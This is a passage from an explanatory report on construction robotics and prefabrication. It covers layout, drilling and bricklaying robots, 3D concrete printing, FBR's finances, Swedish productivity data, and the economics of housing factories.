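Hu and colleagues put the cost at 11 Singapore dollars per square metre with the robot and 16 by hand, but they did not know the robot's price and left it out. A robot working 250 days a year would save 375,000 Singapore dollars. Assuming, as before, that capital and maintenance cost 40% of the price each year, that saving would cover a robot priced at up to about 940,000. Working that many days would require 625 flats a year. With 125 flats, the saving would cover a price of only about 190,000.

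One of the study's four authors co-founded Shanghai Weibuild Technology, which makes the robot and supplied some of the data, and the team describes many of the figures as rough estimates. Singapore is also a favourable place for such robots. Contractors there must reach a minimum score for efficient building methods, and using robots earns them extra points, so a robot can be worth having even if it saves no money.

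In 2023 the contractor MCC Singapore tested a fully autonomous robot for levelling concrete. According to Southeast Asia Construction (2026), the robot needed continuous technical support and frequent software changes as the site changed, and too few local people knew how to run it. In 2024 the company switched to robots that assist workers. Its planning director says in JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation* that it had paid "a very heavy price" for believing that autonomous robots could replace workers.

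### Bright Dream Robotics and the Chinese housing slump

Country Garden, then one of China's largest housebuilders, tried to solve the problem of finding 625 flats a year by making its own robots. It set up a subsidiary, Bright Dream Robotics, in 2018. The subsidiary developed dozens of machines, including robots that levelled concrete floors, painted walls and laid tiles, and sent them to hundreds of sites, many of which were Country Garden's.

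The plan made economic sense. Country Garden built towers of nearly identical flats, and it could choose the designs, the order of the trades and the sites. A robot could go from one tower to the next with little idle time, and engineers could spread development costs over far more flats than any American drywall firm will finish.

Bright Dream's robots also depended on the sales of its parent, Country Garden. Those sales collapsed in the Chinese property crisis, and in 2023 Country Garden defaulted on its foreign debt. Bright Dream lost much of the guaranteed work that had justified its size. This could happen without any technical failure, because even a fast painting robot is expensive when it has no flats to paint. The robots' earlier spread had not shown that independent contractors would pay for them, since Country Garden had its own reasons for using its subsidiary's products.

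### Why marking and drilling came before installation

Layout robots mark lines, drilling robots make holes, and finishing robots apply coatings. None of them has to fit one part to another. People still hang drywall and install wiring and plumbing, work that consists mostly of fitting parts together.

Layout is about the easiest indoor task to automate. The tool hardly touches the building, so the robot can be light enough to carry in a case. The robot also works early, when the floor is nearly empty. Brosque says in Sukel's article that construction sites in general get much more complicated once the foundation is in and the site fills up. If the robot prints a line in the wrong place, a worker who notices can correct it before anybody builds a wall there.

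Drilling is harder because the machine has to lift a tool and push against concrete. But the operation is the same each time, the target is a set of coordinates, and the machine may use one drill bit for thousands of holes.

To hang a drywall sheet, a worker has to cut it around sockets and windows, carry it without breaking the corners, and hold it in place while driving the screws. If the studs are slightly out of line, the worker adjusts the cut or the position. An electrician pulls flexible cable through holes and around bends, and a plumber joins pipes in spaces too small for most robot arms. For this reason, the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings expects people to keep doing installation for the foreseeable future, while robots and software help them with tasks such as layout.

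Several projects are trying to use robots for installation. MCC Singapore's second attempt was a robot that lifts lightweight concrete wall panels in confined spaces while people stay in charge. According to JTC, it raised output per worker by 30% in a joint study with two government agencies. ShieldBot's *Solutions for a Variety of Buildings* describes an EU-funded project to develop a machine with two arms and a flexible third arm to hang boards and add insulation. In August 2026 the project was still at the demonstration stage.

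Another option is to attach the boards in a factory. In a 2023 paper listed by CIFE, Stanford's centre for construction engineering, Brosque, Hawkins and colleagues compared on-site and off-site robots with the traditional way of framing walls and installing drywall. A robot that hangs boards on site therefore has to compete with factory assembly as well as manual installation.

*A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that would go further than the JaiBot by fastening things to the ceiling. It is a lift on a mobile base, with a torso that has room for two robot arms and rises to 3.68 metres. The operator sits in a booth away from the work and moves a small copy of the arm, and the real arm follows. Motors in the copy let the operator feel some of the resistance. Software can alter a command that would cause a collision.

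The team tested drilling, anchoring and bolting in nine laboratory-stage experiments on three ceiling materials at three locations. All three operations worked in concrete and gypsum. In smooth acrylic, the robot could drill, but the anchors and bolts had too little friction to hold.

The prototype had only one arm. A planned second arm would hold an object such as a light fitting while the first fastens it, a step that most drilling robots leave to people. The team had tested the collision software separately, on a different arm. Each machine still needs its own operator, so the clearest benefit would be that nobody has to drill overhead.

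### How widely contractors use them

Reports seem to disagree about how widely these robots are used. Thibault wrote in August 2026 that robots were becoming more common in the industry, and in Sukel's article Brosque calls Dusty and Canvas "really successful". ENR's *The Right Tool for the Job Might Be a Robot* says Dusty's printer is used extensively. But McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* mentions only a few companies' pilots for ceiling drilling and rebar tying, and says such robots "have not yet achieved large-scale deployment". It considers driverless pavers and rollers more successful.

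Considering each task separately resolves much of the disagreement. McKinsey does not include layout in that judgement, and layout has the best evidence of regular use. Rebar tying has moved beyond pilots, since TyBot had worked on more than 65 American projects by 2024. But that is a tiny number over several years in a country with hundreds of thousands of construction firms.

Drilling robots are also used on a small scale. Three of them drilled 9,000 holes in the German tunnel as part of the construction work, but a single JaiBot would drill as many in 18 days at the rate Brosque and Fischer assumed. McKinsey is right about the scale, although some of these machines have clearly passed the pilot stage.

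## Can bricklaying robots and 3D printers replace wall builders?

Hanging drywall and joining pipes are hard for robots because each piece has to fit the ones around it. Bricks also have to fit together, but they are nearly identical and each goes a fixed distance from the last. A house needs thousands of them, and lifting them wears out bricklayers' backs. Inventors have tried to mechanise bricklaying since at least 1899. Some robots now build walls for paying customers, and 3D printers build walls from strips of concrete instead of bricks. With either machine, people still do part of the work on the walls and nearly all of the work on the rest of the house.

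### More than a century of mechanical bricklayers

Different inventors patented mechanical bricklayers in 1899, 1904 and 1924. In a typical design, the machine travelled along the top of the wall, spread a layer of mortar and set down a brick at regular intervals. It could not sense where the brick had ended up. Inventors returned to much the same idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and a 1967 film shows one version, the Motor Mason, at work. None of these machines was a commercial success.

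In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers turned to robot arms with sensors and computer control, in projects such as ROCCO in Europe and SMAS in Japan. In principle, an arm could find a brick, pick it up and put it exactly where a digital plan required. Another early system, BRONCO, had its arm on a mobile platform, but according to Sorensen and colleagues, somebody had to survey the site beforehand and an operator had to supervise the machine continuously.

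Few of these projects got past a prototype. Many avoided mortar by using a more predictable substitute for it or blocks that stack dry, and in 1996 one research group said that mortar was too difficult. A German machine called Multistone 8000 may have reached regular production, but it made wall panels in a factory-like setting with human help.

### Why a wall is harder than it looks

Masons lay bricks on wet mortar, which behaves sometimes like a solid and sometimes like a liquid. Crews mix it on site, so its stiffness varies from batch to batch, and the same push can sink one brick by the right amount and the next by too much. A mason checks each brick against a string line or a level and taps it into place. Nailing with a nail gun doesn't require this checking, because a slightly crooked nail still holds.

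Small errors add up because every course (row of bricks) rests on the one below. If a machine makes each course 0.5 mm too thick, a wall of 40 courses, about 3 m high, ends up 20 mm too high. Random errors of 0.5 mm per course would mostly cancel out, leaving a total error of about 3 mm. A machine can't detect which is happening unless it measures its own work. Clay bricks also shrink unevenly in the kiln, and a mason hides the differences by slightly varying the thickness of the joints.

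The pattern also keeps changing. At a corner, the bricks of two walls interlock, so the machine has to turn them and reach round. At a window, the courses stop, often with a cut brick, and somebody has to place a lintel (a beam over the opening) before the bricks continue above it. Where brick is only the outer layer, metal ties must connect it to the structure behind. American block walls usually need steel reinforcing bars. Even a robot that lays ordinary bricks perfectly may have to stop for a person every few minutes.

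### SAM and the masons who work beside it

SAM (Semi-Automated Mason), a bricklaying robot made by the American firm Construction Robotics, has worked on commercial projects since 2015. It has a robot arm, a mortar dispenser and a conveyor on a wheeled base, and it stands on a scaffold platform that rises with the wall. The arm takes a brick, coats it with mortar and places it according to a digital map of every brick, while sensors correct for the platform's movement. Masons lay the bricks at the ends of the wall, clean up the joints and occasionally tap a brick level, and a technician deals with faults.

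At its best, SAM lays bricks about five times as fast as a mason. If two masons and a technician attend it, the crew lays about 1.7 times as many bricks per person as masons working by hand, not counting the labourers who bring materials under either method. If SAM's speed falls to three times a mason's, the crew lays no more bricks per person than masons do by hand. On short stretches of wall, the machine is barely faster than masons, if at all.

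Using SAM also changes the work of other people on the site. On one job, the wall had too little bracing for SAM's platform, which was much heavier than usual, and this slowed the whole project. On another, the masons switched to a different brick size, so someone had to redo the digital map.

Construction Robotics struggled to find buyers. By the early 2020s it was giving more prominence to a simpler product, MULE, an arm that carries the weight of a concrete block while a mason guides it into place. MULE appears to have sold much better.

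SAM would have had a limited effect on American building even if it had sold well. Most brick in the United States is only a facing, and SAM does not lay the concrete blocks that hold up masonry buildings.

### Hadrian X and the wall without mortar

The Australian company FBR designed its robot, Hadrian X, to build walls from concrete blocks and glue. The machine looks like a truck-mounted crane. Its software converts a digital model of the walls into a list of blocks with coordinates, as Caballar (2022) explains in *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction*. People load pallets of blocks onto the truck. The machine identifies each block, cuts it to a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length if necessary, and sends it along the boom to a laying head at the end.

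A boom 30 m long sways in the wind and shakes when a block moves along it. Sensors track this movement, and the laying head corrects for it hundreds of times a second so that the block stays still relative to the wall. A thin layer of adhesive bonds the block to the one below. The block settles less on adhesive than it would on a bed of mortar, but the adhesive can't make up for much variation in block size. FBR therefore designed its own blocks and has worked with manufacturers on others. Some of its blocks are 12 times the size of a standard brick, so it is misleading to compare the machine's blocks per hour with the number of bricks a bricklayer lays in a day.

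The rates also depend on what the company timed. The Market Online's *FBR (ASX:FBR)* gives both an average rate and a best-hour rate for FBR's first commercial build, in Byford, Western Australia. For a four-bedroom house in nearby Wellard, FBR gives the "laying hours", which presumably leave out some stoppages. Two other figures come from factory tests, one that FBR (2024) called a record and one in FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026). FBR says only that the robot finished the walls of a house in Florida in a single shift.

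| Job | Blocks laid | Blocks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Byford, first commercial build | Not given | 174 on average, 228 in the best hour |
| House in Wellard, 2021 | 4,390 | 151 over 29 laying hours |
| Factory test, 2024 | 751 | 330 |
| House in Florida, November 2024 | 1,912 | 239 if the shift lasted eight hours, 191 if ten |
| Factory test, October 2025 | Not given | More than 285 |

The 2024 record was set over a little more than two hours, at more than twice the rate of the Wellard house. Part of the difference comes from a newer machine, but stops also lower the average rate. A robot that lays 300 blocks an hour but waits five minutes after every 50 averages 200 an hour.

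Even the slower rates save labour. The Florida robot had three operators, so it laid about 640 blocks per person in the shift. A mason might lay 400 blocks a day at a generous estimate, or about 270 per person with one labourer for every two masons, which is less than half the robot crew's rate. But RIBA Journal notes that people still load the blocks and install the wall ties, and workers have installed the reinforcement by hand on Hadrian projects. The labour saving on a finished wall must therefore be smaller than the saving on laying blocks.

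### Forty-odd buildings and no income from walls

FBR has shown that the robot can do the task on real sites. The builds in FBR's *The journey so far* total 40 to 50 buildings, counting each townhouse separately. They include developments of 16 and 8 townhouses, a childcare centre and nine houses in Florida. But some were pilots, and FBR developed and sold the houses in Wellard itself, so the total overstates how many outside customers have paid for walls.

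The Florida houses were a trial for CRH Ventures, part of a large building-materials group. FBR reports that independent checks found all nine met building standards, and that CRH then owed it US$400,000, or about $44,000 a house. CRH also had 45 days to take up an option to form a joint venture. FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) lists no joint venture at the end of 2025. The robot went back to Australia in 2026 because its temporary permission to be in the United States was running out.

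FBR had revenue of A$551,558 in the year to June 2026. All of it came from selling surplus trucks and from a development contract with a Korean shipbuilder, so the bricklaying robot brought in nothing. Tax refunds for research were worth ten times as much. The company had A$27,814 in cash at the end of June, and it expected its auditor to warn of serious doubt about whether it could stay in business. It can raise more cash by issuing shares, as it has done for years.

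FBR (2026) announced a contract under which a customer in Victoria, Australia, would buy at least 5,400 square metres of wall over two years for A$400,000 to A$450,000, including blocks and adhesive. That is A$74 to A$83 per square metre. FBR also has a non-binding agreement with an Australian builder that prices a Hadrian robot at A$7.8 million.

These two prices are hard to reconcile. If capital and maintenance cost 40% of the purchase price each year, as in the earlier examples, the robot costs A$3.12 million a year, or A$2,080 an hour at 75% utilisation. It built about 12 square metres an hour on the Wellard house, so the machine alone would cost A$170 per square metre, twice the contract price. In another factory test, with large clay blocks, the newest robot reached 36 square metres an hour. At that speed the machine would cost A$58 per square metre, leaving A$16 to A$25 for blocks,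 adhesive and crew. But the test lasted only 81 minutes, and a robot working at that speed would finish the two-year contract in 150 hours.

FBR presumably makes a robot for less than the sale price, which would improve the finances of its wall-building service but not those of a builder who buys one. The company has also applied its boom and stabilising technology to other industries. It has sold a welding robot for A$990,000 to a customer that will use it to make barges, and it is developing a machine that lays heat-resistant bricks inside the ladles that hold molten steel. Steel mills have to reline these ladles often, so the machine would repeat the same kind of job instead of moving from house to house.

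### Robots that use ordinary bricks and mortar

Two European companies have gone back to using mortar. One of them, Construction Automation in Britain, developed a machine that runs on a track around the house and can turn corners. A labourer loads bricks and mortar while a skilled worker rides on the machine's tower, fitting ties and lintels and finishing the joints. The company had to abandon a nearly finished prototype house in Yorkshire because of technical problems, then redesigned the track and sensors.

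According to RIBA Journal, the company predicted that it would build a three-bedroom house, with 9,000 bricks and 3,500 blocks, in two weeks. For two people working ten days, that is 625 bricks and blocks per person per day, compared with the magazine's figure of up to 500 bricks for a bricklayer's normal daily output. The gain is useful, particularly since the machine needs no scaffolding, but a week of stoppages would eliminate most of it.

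Monumental, an Amsterdam company founded in 2021, uses three small robots on each wall. One lays the bricks and two bring it materials, while fixed sensors around the site track their positions. *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (Mereu, 2026) describes a nozzle that changes its vibration and flow as the mortar's consistency changes.

The company sells finished walls and keeps the robots. Its first robots could not build corners, so it hired masons to build them at its own expense. A contractor who had bought one of those early machines would have had to solve the problem alone. The robots now build corners, follow patterns, leave gaps for windows, and stop when a mason has to fit a lintel.

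By August 2026, Monumental had more than 150 robots and had built over 100 homes in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. At three robots per team, that is about two homes per team over the company's history. Much of the fleet may be new, but the number of robots is a poor guide to how much work they have done. Monumental has overtaken FBR in homes built, and investors put in another $32 million in July. Its cost per wall and the number of people attending each team would be better evidence of whether the business can last.

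### A four-legged robot stacks blocks

Spot, the four-legged robot from the earlier block-stacking tests, is a much more mobile bricklayer. Sorensen and colleagues programmed it to build a small curved wall, fetching one block at a time from two stacks a short walk away. It used printed markers at each end of the walk to work out its location, and a design program supplied the position and angle of every block.

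The robot Spot built a wall ten times without human help, and the wall never fell down. Each wall had only 14 blocks in four layers. The blocks were wooden, to avoid damaging the robot, and weighed about 550 g each, far less than a real brick. Spot stacked them without mortar.

The robot took an average of 50.5 seconds to lay a block, or about 71 blocks an hour, and finished a wall in about 12 minutes. Picking up and placing each block took 19 of the 50.5 seconds, so the robot could place about 190 blocks an hour at the same arm speed if something else brought them. The researchers had not tried to make it fast.

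The ten successful runs also include some poor placements, because the team counted a run as a failure only if the structure collapsed. In the bottom layer, which stood on a non-slip mat, the median errors were about 1 mm in each direction. Higher up, the smooth wood slid more easily, and the robot was further from the marker on the ground. The second layer had a median angle error of more than 3 degrees, which would be easy to see in a straight brick wall. Nobody measured Spot's accuracy in the outdoor test with steps.

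### How a printer builds a concrete wall

3D concrete printing avoids the problem of placing bricks by making the wall from one continuous material. The printer's head hangs from a gantry, a large frame that straddles the house, and moves in three directions. A few printers use a robot arm instead.

Workers first set up the frame and load the drawing. A pump pushes concrete through a hose to the nozzle, which traces the plan of the walls and leaves a strip a few centimetres wide. The nozzle then rises and lays another strip on top. It leaves gaps for doors and windows. Because it can't print over a gap, somebody has to put a lintel or other support across each one before the wall can continue above it.

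Printed concrete has to flow through the hose and then hold its shape within minutes. At a density of about 2,200 kg per cubic metre, a wall rising *v* metres an hour adds roughly 22*v* kilopascals of pressure to its bottom layer every hour, so that layer must stiffen faster than the load grows.

If the nozzle moves at 20 cm a second and each layer is 2 cm high, a layer around a house with 60 m of wall takes five minutes, and the wall rises 24 cm an hour. In a small building with 15 m of wall, it would rise 96 cm an hour, and the load on the bottom layer would grow four times as fast. The operator might have to slow the printer down to stop the wall from slumping. But if too much time passes between layers, they bond poorly, so hot weather or a blocked hose can leave a weak seam.

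Concrete resists crushing much better than bending or stretching. The Danish printer maker COBOD adds metal fibres to the mix, which limit cracking as the concrete hardens and reduce the need for steel mesh. Where a wall needs longer steel, workers can lay wire between layers or stand bars in hollow parts of the wall, which they then fill with concrete. Pausing to add the steel slows the work, as it did for Hyperion Robotics' printer.

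ICON, an American company that prints houses, advertises concrete with a strength of 6,000 pounds per square inch, four times the figure it gives for a concrete block. A low house uses very little of this strength, because the bottom of a 3 m wall carries only about 9 pounds per square inch from its own weight, plus the load of the roof. The wall's resistance to bending in wind and earthquakes depends more on the steel and on the bond between layers.

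After printing, other trades still have to build the roof, fit the windows and doors, and install the wiring, plumbing and finishes. A two-storey demonstration house that COBOD's printer built in 2020 had no spaces in its walls for pipes or wiring. The printer can leave such spaces if the designer plans them, but someone must then decide where every pipe and socket will go before the walls are printed.

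### What ICON and COBOD have built

By about 2021, ICON had printed two dozen homes in the United States and Mexico, and COBOD had sold more than 20 printers to other firms. Their crew sizes and print times, as RIBA Journal reports them, allow a rough estimate of the labour:

| Printer | Print time | Crew | Worker-hours per square metre of floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOD | 28 hours for a 50 m² house | 2 | 1.1 |
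| ICON | 24 hours for 37 to 46 m² | 3 to 4 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

ICON's figures imply that a house of 2,000 square feet (186 m²) would take 96 to 120 hours to print and about 290 to 480 hours of labour. At $50 an hour, wages would be between $14,000 and $24,000. Setup, pump cleaning, any stoppages, the concrete and the printer would add to the cost. The makers supplied these numbers and did not compare them with a conventional crew building the same house.

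ICON's largest project, begun in 2022 with the housebuilder Lennar, is a development of 100 houses at Wolf Ranch, near Austin. Printing the walls of one house took about three weeks in 2024, which fits the estimate of around 100 hours. Asking prices ran from about $450,000 to $600,000, so any savings on the walls did not make the houses cheap for buyers. In January 2025, ICON cut more than 100 jobs.

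COBOD's customers have printed houses, offices and other buildings in many countries. One of them printed 36 student flats in six buildings in the Danish town of Holstebro. The first building took several weeks to print, and the last took about five days. Repeating a similar building on one site gave the crew practice and spread the setup over more flats. Single-task robots suit large projects for the same reasons.

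### Do faster walls make cheaper houses?

Automating wall building can save buyers only a little because walls make up a small part of a house's price. If half of the framing cost in Lynch's survey is for walls, wall framing and exterior finish together cost about $60,000 a house, or 9% of the sale price. Cutting that cost by a quarter would lower the price by about 2%. A printed or block wall might also replace some insulation or drywall, but its concrete or blocks can cost more than timber.

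Finishing early saves little on a single house either. FBR's planned housebuilding venture, Hadrian Homes, aims to take a house from groundworks to completion in under 100 days. If the robot takes a day to build walls that would take masons a week, it cuts about four working days from the schedule. This helps only if the roofers can come four days sooner. At Lynch's average financing cost, a 4% shorter job would save around $400.

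FBR's better argument for its robot is accuracy rather than laying speed. Because the walls match the digital model closely, a factory can make roof trusses, window frames and even kitchens before the walls are up, instead of waiting for someone to measure them. This could shorten construction by weeks rather than days. But the builder has to fix the design early and trust that the walls will be accurate, and the suppliers have to work from the same model. An ordinary contractor who hires a robot for a day cannot arrange this. Hadrian Homes would control the whole process, but the Western Australian government turned down its application for support, and the venture remains a plan.

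Printers also give architects more freedom, because a curved wall needs no mould and takes little longer to print than a straight one. The Swiss cost comparison supports this, since the robot was cheaper than hand work only for the double-curved wall. But most buyers want rooms that fit straight cupboards and beds, so this freedom is more useful for unusual buildings than for making ordinary houses cheaper.

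A shortage of bricklayers is a stronger reason to use these machines. "There aren't enough people to build houses fast enough," FBR's chief innovation officer told Caballar. In countries where most houses have brick walls, such as the Netherlands and Britain, a builder who can't find a crew may have to leave a house half-built. A robot could then be worth hiring even if its wall cost slightly more than a mason's. American builders who use timber frames need masons less, and they can buy prefabricated panels. Monumental still needs a mason to fit the lintels, but one mason could move from wall to wall fitting them while the robots lay the bricks.

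## Does building in factories reduce the labour needed?

Prefabrication, which means making parts of a building in a factory and assembling them on site, reduces the work done on site. But some of that work only moves into the factory, where people still do much of it by hand. The best measurements of productivity, from Sweden, show an advantage of only about 10% for prefabrication. Prefabrication looks like the easiest way to automate construction because a factory removes many of the obstacles that robots face on a building site. The floor is level, the light is constant, and each wall reaches the machine in the same position.

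### From roof trusses to whole houses

The simplest prefabricated parts are components such as roof trusses, the triangular timber frames that hold up a roof. A plant cuts and joins the timber, and the framing crew lifts the finished trusses onto the walls. Builders buy trusses this way even for houses they would not call prefabricated. Pro Builder's *Study will home building finally evolve* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that site builders increasingly rely on factory-made components, with some cost savings and quality gains.

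Precutting timber is an old idea. Sears, the American mail-order retailer, sold about 70,000 kit homes between 1908 and 1940, according to *Can prefab housing make a comeback?* (Scruggs, 2026). The kits included precut timber, doors and even paint, but the buyer still had to put everything together.

A panel is a flat section of wall, floor or roof. Some are bare frames with boards on one side, while others already contain insulation and windows. A volumetric module is a finished room or part of a house that a crane sets in place. British officials call modules Category 1 and flat-pack kits Category 2, according to The Construction Index's *Lords tell government look overseas for prefab solutions*.

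Manufactured homes, once known as mobile homes, are a separate category in the United States. The factory builds the whole house on a steel chassis, to a federal code that overrides state and local construction standards, while a modular house has to meet the building code of the place where it will stand.

Trucks carry more empty space when the factory finishes more of the building, because panels stack flat but a module takes up as much space on the road as it will in the building. Vernon, an engineering blogger, calculates that a Toyota Camry is worth about seven times as much per cubic foot as a house, and says transport limits prefabricated buildings to customers within a few hundred miles of the factory.

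### How a factory makes a module

The process starts with a design freeze, the date after which nobody may change the drawings. A developer of software for factory-built housing told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) that design teams on ordinary projects are sometimes still making decisions two years after work has started. A factory needs even trivial decisions to be made at the beginning. If the buyer moves the kitchen sink after the freeze, the factory may have to change the pipes, the hole in the floor and the module underneath.

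A computer-controlled saw then cuts the timber to length. A worker or a robot lays the pieces on a framing table, and a machine nails them together and fastens boards to the frame. Sawing, nailing and panel framing are the most automated steps because the pieces are straight and stiff, and the machine can take every nail's position from the design. According to Robot Today's *Modular, Prefab & 3D Printing*, two North American companies, BotBuilt and Promise Robotics, convert a building information model into instructions for their robots, so nobody has to program each new panel.

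Workers join the walls, floor and ceiling into a box-shaped module, which moves from one station to the next. Electricians pull cables through the studs, plumbers connect the pipes, and other workers hang drywall, paint and fit cupboards. In most factories, people do all of this by hand. The cables are as floppy and the spaces under sinks as cramped as they are on site, but the work is easier because parts are within reach and a plumber may fit the same bathroom twenty times in a row. Autovol, which uses both robots and workers at its factory in Idaho, says its modules are up to 95% complete when they ship.

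While the factory builds the modules, a crew on site lays the foundations and brings in water, drains and power. Trucks deliver the modules and a crane stacks them. Workers fasten them together, connect the pipes and cables, seal the outside, and patch the finishes along the joints. The building may need more timber than one framed on site, because each module has to withstand being transported and lifted, and neighbouring modules each have their own wall.

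The Chicago builder Kinexx makes a house of ten modules in about seven days and then takes 45 to 60 days to finish it on site, according to NAR, the American estate agents' association. Nearly nine-tenths of the time is therefore spent on site. The labour must be split more evenly than the time, because many people can work on the ten modules at once, but much of the work still remains when the modules leave the factory.

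### Hours saved and hours moved

Suppose a flat takes 1,000 hours of work on site, while a modular version takes 350 hours on site and 550 in the factory and on the road. Prefabrication then cuts site labour by 65% but total labour by only 10%. The cut in site labour still matters to a contractor who can't find workers near the site.

A well-run factory could save labour without robots. Keeping materials close and the order of work fixed can cut the waiting and walking that Shahtaheri recorded on site.

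Building in a factory can lower the wage bill without reducing the hours worked, if the factory is somewhere with lower wages. Wolf Street's *Modular Construction* (2021) compares carpenters in Boise, Idaho, at $18 an hour with carpenters in the San Francisco Bay Area at $50. At those rates, moving 500 hours of carpentry from the Bay Area to a Boise factory cuts the wage bill from $25,000 to $9,000. Modular companies claim to cut construction costs by up to 40%, but one owner told Wolf Street that a modular project had cost as much as ordinary building and taken as long.

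The most detailed measurements come from Stehn and Jimenez (2024), in *Industrialized house building productivity growth*. They collected figures for 2013 to 2020 from four Swedish companies that build multi-storey housing from timber modules, covering 103 projects and 8,417 flats. To measure labour productivity, they took each company's sales, subtracted the goods and services it bought in, and divided the result by the hours its employees worked. The average was 538 kronor an hour, compared with 490 in Swedish construction generally and 589 in manufacturing.

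At those averages, the module builders needed about 9% fewer hours to produce the same value. The true difference could be much smaller or larger. The 90% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 497 to 579 kronor for the module builders and 467 to 513 for construction. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 48 kronor barely exceeds the combined margin of error of 47. The comparison group is also a poor match, because civil engineering, such as roads and bridges, makes up about 64% of its output. A company can also raise this measure by charging higher prices, without saving any hours.

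In *HUD's Past, Present, and Future Role in Accelerating U.S. Offsite Construction*, a report for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Rupnik, Smith and Schmetterer treat the Swedish result as definitive proof that factories have higher labour productivity. But Stehn and Jimenez themselves say the overlap allows them only to indicate an advantage. The companies also reported their own figures, a weakness that *Productivity measures for Industrial construction* (Luleå University of Technology, 2023) acknowledges in a related survey of 9,334 homes.

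The differences in cost and time look larger. Among buildings finished in 2018, the 15 factory-built projects cost 32% less per square metre than the 39 conventional ones and took 3.3 months less from the start of design to the final inspection. But the conventional figures came from earlier questionnaire studies that relied on managers' estimates, and the comparison did not adjust for the complexity of the buildings. Stehn and Jimenez also report that the factory builders needed about a sixth as much project time per square metre, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 3.3 months on buildings of roughly similar size.

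Even these specialists did only 45% of the work in the factory, measured by cost, with individual projects ranging from 19% to 72%. If robots cut the cost of the factory's share by a fifth, the whole building would cost 9% less. Despite the specialists' years of practice, the average time from design to completion rose by 51% between 2014 and 2020, while the average building grew by only 24%.

A widely quoted 2019 report on modular construction by the consulting firm McKinsey forecast that projects could finish 20 to 50% sooner and cost up to 20% less, but that costs could rise by up to 10% if transport and materials outweighed the labour saved. In Britain, a House of Lords committee heard contradictory evidence on whether factory-built homes cost more or less than others. It found clear benefits in taller buildings but no clear cost advantage for houses of two or three storeys, according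 to Morby (2024), in *Government wasted millions on failed MMC housing push*. A possible reason is that a tower has many identical rooms, while a small housing scheme may have only a few of each type.

### Why Sweden and Japan build more in factories

The share of a country's housing that counts as factory-built depends heavily on the definition. NAHB's *Market Share for Modular and Other Non-Site Built Housing in 2024* (2025) gives 3% for the United States, using a narrow official definition that excludes manufactured homes and ordinary houses with factory-made trusses. A survey with a wider definition of panels puts panelised building alone at 5 to 12%.

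| Country | Kind of housing | Share of new homes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Modular and panelised single-family houses | 3%, down from 7% in 1998 |
| United States, 1998 | Manufactured homes | About 25% |
| Sweden | Single-family houses made off site | More than 80% |
| Sweden | Multi-storey housing with factory-made timber frames | Nearly 20% |
| Japan, 2021 | Prefabricated homes approved under the national certification system | Less than about 15% |

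Where the table names a kind of housing, the percentage is a share of that kind. The percentages for manufactured and Japanese homes are shares of all new homes. The Japanese figure is an estimate based on statistics from Rupnik and colleagues. About 28% of new homes in Japan used the certification system, and less than half of those were prefabricated. Japan's share is therefore well above America's modular share but far below Sweden's for single-family houses.

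Japan's government set out in 1962 to raise prefabricated housing from under 1% of construction to 15% in ten years. Its housing loan agency offered favourable mortgages for approved designs. From 1973, a company could have a whole building system certified and then use it for houses of different designs, with faster permits and inspections. The government favoured firms that handled design, manufacture, assembly and sales together. Such a firm could improve one system over many houses, and it didn't have to persuade an architect or a general contractor to use its product.

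Sweden supported research into factory-made timber houses in the 1930s and lent money to modernise its forestry industry. It adopted a national building code in 1950. Between 1965 and 1974 the government's Million Homes Programme supplied a large, steady flow of orders, and about half of the homes used factory-built parts. Concrete panels lost most of their market after the programme ended, but timber factories kept selling detached houses to private buyers. A new code in the mid-1990s lifted the two-storey limit on timber buildings, which allowed those firms to start building blocks of flats.

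The United States also had large housing factories, but modular builders there face rules that vary between states and towns. Manufactured homes avoid this problem because they are built to a federal code, and factories delivered 373,000 of them in 1998. Deliveries have since fallen, partly because buyers have trouble getting ordinary mortgages and less land is zoned for these homes. American modular and panel factories therefore never had both a national market and the financing available to buyers of site-built houses.

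Uniform rules are probably not enough. In the 1980s Britain introduced performance-based building regulations, which let a builder prove that a new method works instead of following a prescribed one, but its factories still failed. Sweden and Japan also had experienced firms with steady orders.

A large market share for factory-built homes doesn't prove that factories save much labour. In *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, the engineer Brian Potter finds little evidence that prefabrication has raised productivity or lowered costs for Swedish single-family houses. He finds the evidence for flats somewhat better, but is not confident in it.

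### Governments that require modules

Singapore and Hong Kong went further than offering loans. Since 2014, Singapore has required buyers of selected plots of government land to build with factory-finished modules. Hong Kong's government has required modules for many types of its own buildings since 2020. Both cities have expensive land, crowded sites and many tall buildings with repeated rooms, and they can bring in modules from places with lower wages.

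Singapore's building authority, which promotes building in factories, says it can save up to 40% in labour and time. A fair test would include the hours worked in the factories, many of which are in Malaysia or mainland China. Fitting out a module in mainland China reduces the work on Hong Kong's sites whether robots or people do the fitting-out.

The requirements do guarantee orders, which matters more to a factory than it does to a builder who hires subcontractors for each job.

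### What happens when orders halve

A factory has to pay its rent, loans and permanent staff whether or not anyone is buying houses. If these fixed costs are *F* a year, the factory makes *N* homes, and each home needs another *c* for materials, hourly labour, transport and site work, then:

Cost per home = *F*/*N* + *c*

A factory might have fixed costs of $20 million a year and other costs of $160,000 per home. At 500 homes a year, the fixed costs add $40,000 to each home, for a total of $200,000. If orders fall to 250, the fixed costs add $80,000 and the total rises to $240,000. If each home sells for $210,000, the drop in orders turns a yearly profit of $5 million into a loss of $7.5 million.

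The factory breaks even at 400 homes, so losing only a fifth of its orders wipes out the profit. A conventional builder whose orders halve can hire fewer subcontractors, and its cost per house stays about the same or even falls as subcontractors compete for work. Factory-built homes therefore become relatively more expensive when demand is weakest.

### Operation Breakthrough

Operation Breakthrough was the largest American attempt to industrialise housing. In 1968, Congress set a target of 26 million new or renovated homes in ten years, and HUD started the programme to find factory methods that could help meet it. The government paid aerospace and defence companies to take part and put a rocket scientist in charge (Mortice, 2026, *Inside the Space-Age Bid To Build Millions of Homes in Factories*).

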